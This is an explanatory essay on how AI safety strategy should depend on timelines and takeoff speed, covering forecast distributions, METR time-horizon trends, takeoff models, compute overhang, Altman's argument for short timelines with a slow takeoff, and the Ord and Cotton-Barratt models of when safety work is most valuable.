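# How AI strategy should depend on timelines and takeoff speed

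## What timelines and takeoff speed mean, and where estimates stand

People who want the arrival of very powerful AI to go well have to plan without knowing when it will come ("timelines") or how fast it will then improve ("takeoff speed"). Both affect ordinary decisions, such as whether a student should begin a five-year doctorate or whether a legislature should write a law before the evidence is clear.

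Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. For planning, the more useful term is *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the examples of AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its developers did not intend) and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and the upheaval afterwards would probably disrupt any that mature later. He admits that the threshold is vague, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley even though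 hikers climbing into it can't tell exactly when they entered.

### Why a timeline is not a date

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives, and a single year summarises it badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, for example, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Ord reproduces his forecast, as it stood earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance left out at each end.

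Because the forecast has a long right-hand tail, its median can stay just as far away as years pass. Ord splits the same forecast by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Suppose January 2029 arrives without such a system, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, so his new median would be where the old distribution reached 64%, which is about January 2033. His median was four years away in 2026, and it would be four years away again in 2029. The forecast would still have been reasonable, even though its most likely year had passed without such a system.

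Much public confusion comes from the gap between the most likely year and the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Ord's own distribution has the same shape but is wider. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Under this distribution, AI might transform the world within a few years, but it will probably take more than a decade. Ord suspects that much of the quarrel between "short" and "long" timelines is between people making these two compatible claims.

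The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years, and a long one meant no sign of AGI for thirty. By Ord's account of her essay, people with short timelines now talk of the next five years, and many staunch defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty, roughly what "short" used to mean. Plans are easier to compare if "short" always means arrival within about five years and "long" means two decades or more, even though many people who call their own timelines long now fall in between.

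### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found central estimates in the 2030s among prediction markets and among models that project from growth in computing power. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Respondents in the same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines. Changes of wording within one definition could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. The survey's answers are also three years old, a long time in this field. Sarma and colleagues place more trust in the direction of change, since estimates moved earlier under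 every method they reviewed.

The newest forecasts are much earlier, and most of the change came in one month. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them,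 had given even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

This deserves weight, with some reservations. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Their largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full.

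The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 new data had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored measurable progress up to July at about 75% of the pace in their scenario. In November, the speed-up that AI was giving to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Those two comparisons measure different things, but anyone who had tied a plan to the group's latest median would have had to replace it several times in a year.

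Changing a single disputed assumption can shift a timeline estimate by more than a year and a half. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) rebuilt the AI Futures model to distinguish between two kinds of research judgement. The first is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means a better product in the world, where feedback is slow and gaming is hard to catch. If the second skill improves as fast as the first, the model's forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is June 2027, but if it improves at a sixth of that rate, the forecast is February 2029.

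All these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but whether to slow it is under debate. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds to that letter.

The distribution is therefore still broad, but considerably more of the probability is now on early dates. Even at the top of the AI Futures range, the probability of 2028 or later is about one in three.

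### How to measure a takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching top human researchers to far surpassing them. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, which is too short to respond with new laws or research programmes. A gradual one takes several years, leaving time to observe problems and correct them.

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop. Better AI can do more and better AI research, which produces still better AI. If this loop is strong enough to speed up progress by itself, the result is a period of rapid improvement called an *intelligence explosion*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the November findings moved him strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back the loop later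 on.

Researchers have defined takeoff speed in different ways. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at around 3% a year, which doubles output in a little over two decades, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be the fastest economic boom in history.

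The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an earlier starting point to a more specific endpoint. Takeoff starts at the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project estimates that this interval lasts about 18 months at full speed (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

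These measures can give different results for the same takeoff. Eighteen months is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though his endpoint is further off. The same takeoff could easily count as fast on Christiano's test because, starting from present growth rates, economic output may not have time to double over four years before it first doubles in one. The takeoff could also be over inside the laboratories before it had much effect on economic statistics, because firms take time to adopt what researchers build. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the pace inside the laboratories is the more relevant measure.

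Speed is also easy to confuse with *discontinuity*, a jump well above the earlier trend. A takeoff can be fast without one, and Gan's model of the 18 months shows how. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as AI at the start, for the same computing power. Let F be progress from the Automated Coder (0) to the final milestone (1), and let research speed double whenever research computing power quadruples, the illustration Gan gives. The rate of progress is then proportional to

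10^F × 2^(t/12),

with t in months. Solving for a total of 18 months gives F ≈ 0.18 after nine months and F = 0.5 only after fifteen. Half the distance falls in the last three months, on a perfectly smooth curve. An observer who knew the curve could see the end coming. In a discontinuous takeoff even that observer would get no warning from the trend.

### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measure of the present pace is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve for the chance of success has the form

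p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human benchmark is a capable newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also be much more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

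*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after another 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

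Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doublings also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so part of the early growth required little improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty increases fairly steadily with task length, which makes the recent doublings more meaningful than the early ones.

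It is harder to tell what a time horizon implies for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. More damagingly, Naam also observes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The AI Futures Project now relies less on the trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

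### Why both unknowns matter for planning

The date limits what people can finish beforehand, and the speed limits what they can still do once the signs are clear. In the 18-month takeoff above, the halfway mark comes three months before the end, so a government that waited for it and then needed six months to act would be three months too late. If the same curve took six years, the government would have about a year left at the halfway mark.

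A late but fast takeoff therefore gives people years to prepare but almost no chance to correct mistakes once it starts, so whatever they will need has to be ready beforehand. If takeoff is early but gradual, they will be unprepared but can learn as they go. Because the dates are uncertain, Ord proposes a portfolio that hedges against early arrival without abandoning work that takes longer. But timelines and takeoff speed have to be hedged together, because if AI greatly sped up AI research, it would both bring the date forward and shorten the takeoff.

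## How arrival date and takeoff speed are linked

Many forecasters expect a fast takeoff if transformative AI arrives soon. But the link between arrival date and takeoff speed is fairly weak, and there is a reasonable argument that takeoff would be faster if transformative AI arrived late.

### Why an early arrival would tend to be fast

AI can speed up its own development through three feedback loops. It can improve software (the algorithms for training and running AI), design better chips, and help produce more chips, for instance by running factories and building new ones. The software loop is the quickest, since a better algorithm works on chips that companies already own. Companies have to manufacture a new chip design before they can use it, and a large increase in production needs new factories.

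Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that AI will probably take over the faster feedback loops in AI development first. If it takes over AI research in 2027, it would be improving itself almost entirely through software, and the takeoff could be over in months. But if good ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, the software loop would be too weak to sustain itself. Rapid progress would then have to wait until AI could also design or build chips, so it would come later and its pace would be limited by chip manufacturing.

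The other reason is that the harder and more expensive each step up in intelligence is, the longer AI will take to match top researchers and then to surpass them. An early arrival would therefore suggest that the remaining steps are easy too, although the difficulty could change around the human level.

### What Davidson's model implied

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put numbers on this link. He started the clock early, at AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and stopped it at AI that could automate all of them. Progress between those points depends on *effective compute*:

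effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Effective compute includes algorithmic progress, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the computation. His simulations gave a median takeoff of about three years and a median AGI date of 2043.

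If AGI is easy to build, takeoff in this model is shorter for two reasons. First, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be larger than the distance left to AGI, so if AGI is close, the gap must be small. Second, if AGI comes early, the largest training run will still use only a small share of the world's AI chips, and developers can raise that share quickly, perhaps threefold a year, until they reach a ceiling. Davidson calculated that without help from AI, a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years to cross. A 100-fold gap would take only two or three, because developers could get a factor of ten just by using more of the existing chips.

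Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), indicates how strong the link is. When he cut his median estimate of the computation needed for AGI by a factor of 100,000, his chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25% to 40%, and his chance of one shorter than three years rose from 50% to 70%. Even then, he thought takeoff was more likely than not to last over a year.

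Davidson found the opposite relation when he held the difficulty of AGI fixed. Making takeoff two years shorter then delayed AGI by three years. A long takeoff, in his sense, means that AI becomes useful to researchers well before AGI, and their extra productivity brings AGI forward. So if AGI is easier to build, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster, but for a given difficulty, AGI arrives earlier when takeoff is slower. The first relation matters more to forecasters because they don't know how hard AGI is, while the second will matter for judging Altman's argument below.

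Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed, so his model's original dates are outdated. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What later models add

The AI Futures Project's own model, from December 2025, has the same correlation. Its takeoff depends mainly on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has fully automated AI research, what matters is whether each doubling of the speed-up it provides takes less time than the doubling before. Let b be the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings. If the first takes time T, then the first n together take

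T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b).

Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and consider five doublings, a 32-fold increase. At b = 0.7, the value in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, they take 11 months. At b = 1.2, the median in the newer model, they take 30 months. (Both figures count improvements in research taste alone. Growth in computing power would shorten them.)

The feedback loop was very aggressive (b below 0.7) in 17% of all the simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI became superhuman at coding in 2027. Early arrival thus roughly doubled the chance of such a loop, but most early arrivals still didn't have one. Some of the correlation comes from the modellers' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at research taste. This assumption is reasonable, but it means that the simulations are not independent evidence for the link.

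Very fast takeoffs became less likely in the AI Futures Project's model in August 2026, when the group added the time developers need to train a new AI before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also thinks that automated chip research, which the model omits, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. If most of the probability lies between those extremes, a planner can infer less about takeoff speed from the arrival date.

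According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought in March 2025 that the software loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

### Compute overhang

The main argument for a sudden late arrival is *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power much larger than the best available algorithms need or can use well. If AI lacks one key idea and chips accumulate during the years it takes to find it, whoever finds it can immediately apply it at enormous scale. The stock could be large. Davidson assumed in 2023 that once people recognised AI's economic potential, spending on AI chips and computation per dollar would each double about every three years, so the amount of computation bought each year would double every 18 months and grow about a hundredfold in a decade.

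Kokotajlo doubts his own group's correlation because he suspects that late takeoffs could be extremely fast. He expects a lot of computing power to have accumulated by then, and he thinks the first methods to cross the threshold will probably waste it, leaving room for rapid gains in efficiency.

The reply is that an early arrival also leaves a lot of room to scale up computation. In 2023 Davidson estimated that developers could still raise the largest training run's share of the world's AI computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 they could raise it by a factor of only 10 to 100. Some readers of Altman's essay made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, suggesting that there would be a large overhang if AI transformed the world before companies came close to using the chips they could buy.

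Both kinds of slack are real. Which is more dangerous depends on whether algorithms improve through many small steps or a few large ones. With small steps, companies put new chips to use as they arrive, so few sit unused until a better algorithm is found. A sudden late takeoff requires a large algorithmic advance that is still missing. The steady growth in AI's time horizons fits small steps better, but present methods could still stall, and something quite different could eventually replace them.

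### The four combinations

Forethought describes how the world might look if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table's early-and-fast row follows the 2027 scenario, and its late-and-gradual row follows the 2045 scenario. The other two rows are inferences that keep each date but change the takeoff speed.

| Combination | Who probably leads | How prepared institutions are | How much warning there is |
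|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | A current US front-runner, perhaps with a decisive advantage | Little AI in government, no binding international agreements | Very little before takeoff, and months during it |
| Early and gradual | US companies at first, with rivals able to catch up | Unready at the start, but able to learn and legislate | Little before takeoff, several years during it |
| Late and fast | The US or China, perhaps through a company that doesn't exist yet | Used to AI and better informed, but too slow to respond once takeoff starts | Long experience of weaker AI, then months |
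| Late and gradual | The US or China, about equally likely | AI long established in government and the economy, and two more decades of safety research | The most, both before and during takeoff |

The 2035 scenario falls in between. The US probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. AI may have gone through a brief slump, and other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. A late arrival improves China's chances further, partly because the feedback loop in chip production is more likely to drive a late explosion, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

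Takeoff speed also affects who leads, because a fast takeoff turns a small lead into a large gap. The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones in August 2026. On Gan's 18-month curve, a rival that far behind would have covered a quarter of the distance when the leader finished. If the same curve were stretched over six years, the rival would have covered nearly two-thirds.

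Preparedness in the two early rows could be even worse than it looks. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI comes within one to four years, governments will have to do much of their preparation in far less time, and events may overtake it entirely.

### Altman's case for early and gradual

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. He argued that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it, which few people in AI safety would dispute. His preference for short timelines was more controversial. He wrote that they seemed "more amenable to coordination" and would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

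In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Lintz tried to build the strongest version of this case, without fully accepting it. They concede that a late, gradual takeoff would be safer still if it could be relied on, but argue that takeoff is more likely to be gradual if AI comes early. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier then, all of them Western and most openly supportive of safety work, so an agreement to slow down at a dangerous point looked easier than it would later. Hadshar and Lintz add that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments can respond to them. It might therefore be worth losing some months before takeoff to gain some during it.

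One reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed. Companies can, however, make AI arrive sooner, and if Davidson and the AI Futures Project are right about the correlation, a takeoff that comes early is also more likely to be fast. Altman's defenders can fairly reply that the correlation comes largely from how hard AGI is to build, which no company can change. For a given difficulty, a company that scales up sooner uses up some of the world's spare chip capacity, which removes one way for progress to accelerate later.

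This answer is weaker if the same company is also trying to expand the supply of chips. Altman later sought funding for chip manufacturing, and *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) argues that this contradicted his reasoning about overhang. One possible defence is that if superintelligence is coming on a fixed date, starting takeoff sooner must make it longer. A commenter on the article replied that the date isn't fixed. More chips could make takeoff end sooner as well as start sooner.

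The coordination argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder, because ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. China is also much closer to the frontier than the argument assumed. If Western companies with a seven-month lead agreed among themselves to stop, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months at their current pace.

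That leaves the trade of time now for time later. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz guessed that six months of delay now would cost about three months later, when AI is more capable. Speeding up would reverse the trade. Let v be the value of a month during takeoff compared with a month now, and p the chance that speeding up really does return the three months. Speeding up is then worthwhile if

3 × p × v > 6, or p × v > 2.

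Another reader thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. At v = 10, p only has to be above 20%, but at v = 3 it has to be above two-thirds. Both thresholds are too low, because they assume that a failed attempt costs only the six months, when a more intense race could also shorten the takeoff. In his essay, Altman himself expects the final stages to go quickly even if the transition starts slowly, and extra months would probably be worth the most in those stages.

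## Models of when safety work is worth most

The value of work done now relative to work done later also matters to people who can't influence when powerful AI arrives, because it should affect which kind of work they do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described five effects that make the value of an hour's work depend on when it is done. One favours waiting and four favour starting early.

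### Ord's five effects

*Nearsightedness* favours late work, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk was more pressing, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

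*Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, and redirecting it if so. This work is more valuable when done early, because more of the field's later effort benefits from the correction.

Similarly, *self-improvement* is worth more when done early, because people who train first have more years to use the training. Ord uses the term for lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better management or political influence.

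*Growth* is also best started early. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour much faster, at least until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Ord guessed that an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

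Some research benefits from an early start because of its *serial depth*, meaning that it has many stages that must be done in order. Builders can't begin the second storey of a skyscraper before they finish the first, and extra people at the end of such a research problem won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

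In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Given these effects, he recommended about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most specialist research afterwards. Some research still had to come early, to check that the risk was credible and to give the subject academic standing. Twelve years later, a reader commenting on the Global Priorities Project version of the essay thought that the movement was still short of talent and influence, and had several times drawn resources away from the activities that made it grow.

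This order works only if there is enough time. Thirty years is long enough to recruit people who recruit others, but if AI arrives in three, many of the recruits will still be in training.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that if extra effort has diminishing returns, an hour of preparation should do more good for an early arrival of AI than for a late one. Only people who are already around can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will get a chance to prepare for a late one, so fewer hours go into the early scenario. The size of the difference depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

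His answer comes from an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose that solving a problem takes some amount of effort D, that less than D achieves nothing, and that nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. Making AI safe might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat D as equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort between the two limits. If the limits are a and b, the chance of success with total effort r is

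P(r) = ln(r/a) / ln(b/a),

and the chance that one more unit of effort makes the difference is the slope of that curve,

1 / (r × ln(b/a)).

With limits of 100 and 1,000,000, every doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 1,000 as when it is 10,000.

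In this formula, r is all the work people will have done by the deadline, not just what they have done so far. An extra unit of work changes the outcome only if everyone else's work would have fallen just short. It makes no difference if others would have solved the problem in time anyway or missed by a long way.

The width of the range of possible difficulties matters much less, so Cotton-Barratt left it out of his simple model. If one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and another's only three, the comparison between them changes by a factor of two.

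### The first model: direct work

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios. In S ("soon"), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in L ("later") it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of a little extra work on S, relative to the same amount on L, is then

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant present work will be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total work that each problem will receive if it turns out to be the real one. The last ratio is inverted because a unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

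For numbers he asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median of eight estimates for the probability ratio was 0.22, which amounts to an 18% chance of "soon" if AI arrives within 70 years. Five people estimated each of the other two ratios, with medians of 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources. The result is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so extra work on the less likely scenario was worth about three times as much.

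The individual estimates varied widely. The lowest figures for all three ratios multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150. But if only one ratio varies and the other two stay at their medians, only the resource ratio can reverse the answer. It has to be above 3 for early work to be worth more, and the five estimates of it were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

Uncertainty about r also raises the value of extra work. If the total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, its average is 5,500, but an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 1,800. Most of that expected value comes from the case in which few other people work on the problem.

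### The second model: work that attracts more work

The assumption that today's work has no effect on later work is implausible for a young field, where early papers and organisations draw people in. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model with the opposite assumption. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and anything that raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher ever after. Since returns are logarithmic, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The only question is how large a percentage one unit of work adds now, which depends on h, the amount of work people have already done:

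p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem was now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

The models differ in what happens to the extra unit of work as the field grows. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work and will reach 1,000 by an early deadline or 10,000 by a late one. In the first model, an extra researcher-year stays one researcher-year, which is 0.1% of the total at the early deadline and 0.01% at the late one. In the second, it grows in proportion to the field, reaching 10 researcher-years by the early deadline and 100 by the late one. That is 1% of the total in both cases, because the extra time to grow exactly offsets the dilution from a larger field.

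Modest growth is enough to overturn the first model's result. Effort aimed at the late scenario is worth more if each unit grows into more than 3.3 times as much work by the late date as by the early one. The midpoints of Cotton-Barratt's two periods are 35 years apart, so this requires growth of just over 3.5% a year, about what Ord expected from investing money. The first model is still the better guide for work that does nothing to attract people or money.

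Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between his models, and that the second favoured late work too much because it allowed unlimited growth. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that early scenarios probably deserved more attention than they were getting. He also suspected a bias against early scenarios, because if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, people who prepare for that will look foolish 99 times out of 100. That was a fair worry in 2015, but it is much less convincing now that so many people in AI safety openly plan for AI to arrive in the next few years.

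### The first model with present-day numbers

Cotton-Barratt counted any date up to 2035 as "soon". His result of 3.3 was a reason to prepare for AI arriving within two decades, at a time when few people did, but it doesn't apply to a choice between planning for 2028 and planning for 2040. Ord's current median of 2038 is only three years after the period in which the Oxford researchers thought AI so unlikely to arrive.

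The same formula can be run again with new periods. What follows is an illustration, not a forecast. Let "soon" mean arrival within five years, by the end of 2031, and let 2046 stand for every later date. Keep the old relevance ratio of 1.5, for want of anything better. (The Global Priorities Project once proposed to estimate nearsightedness from how well people had foreseen the remedies for past challenges, which would be more solid than five guesses.)

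The probability depends on whom one believes:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel whose median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance of its coming by 2039. That makes 20% by 2039, so 5% by 2031 is a reasonable reading.
- Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, put the chance that a book started now would come too late at about one in five, so 20% serves for him.
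- The range that Lifland and colleagues gave for arrival before 2028 has its middle at 50%, which is a cautious figure for 2031.

These three forecasts are for somewhat different milestones, but the gaps between them are much larger than a change of definition would explain.

For resources, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others, with the technical staff growing by 21% a year. If the total safety work ever done grows at the same rate, it will be about 17 times (1.21¹⁵) as large in 2046 as in 2031. Critics in the comments thought the count missed many people outside dedicated safety organisations, but this doesn't affect the ratio as long as the missing share stays constant.

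The assumption of steady growth may be wrong, however, because funding is rising much faster than that. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic together gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.7 billion in 2026, though these totals may include some double counting. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels for a new wave of giving. Money that arrives before 2031 helps in the early scenario too, so faster growth need not leave late scenarios even better supplied. If the field grew tenfold in three years and then stopped growing, the cumulative total by 2046 would be only about 5 times the total by 2031.

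| Forecast | Chance of arrival by 2031 | Value of early relative to late work, steady growth (17) | The same, boom then plateau (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 20% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% or more | 26 or more | 7.5 or more |

With the expert panel's probabilities, early work is worth more if the resource ratio is above about 13. With Ord's, later work is worth more only if the ratio is below 2.7. With those of Lifland and colleagues, early work is worth more even if the two scenarios receive equal resources. The resource totals leave out research done by AI itself, which could be far larger.

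Work on the early scenario is worth much less under the second model. In 2015 the late scenario had been studied for longer, but most technical safety staff now study present-day language models, so the early scenario has probably received more work. If it has received three times as much, Ord's probabilities make work on it worth 0.25 × 1/3, or about one twelfth, as much as work on the late scenario. For anyone whose probabilities are near Ord's, it therefore matters a great deal whether a project would bring in new people and money or only solve a technical problem.

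### Where the logarithmic assumption fails

All these results depend on deep uncertainty about how hard the problem is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts building a railway, where planners know the cost to within a factor of two or three, with proving Fermat's last theorem, which could have taken six months but took more than three centuries. Both are all-or-nothing, since a mostly finished railway or proof is worth little, but only the proof has anything like logarithmic returns, because its difficulty was so uncertain.

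If making AI safe is more like the railway, the neglect of early scenarios may not be a reason to work on them. With steady growth, the technical field will have put in about 10,000 researcher-years by 2031 and 170,000 by 2046. If people knew that success takes between 100,000 and 200,000, extra work for the early scenario would be wasted because the field would fall far short, while extra work for the late scenario might well be decisive. If they knew it takes between 8,000 and 20,000, only the early scenario would need extra work.

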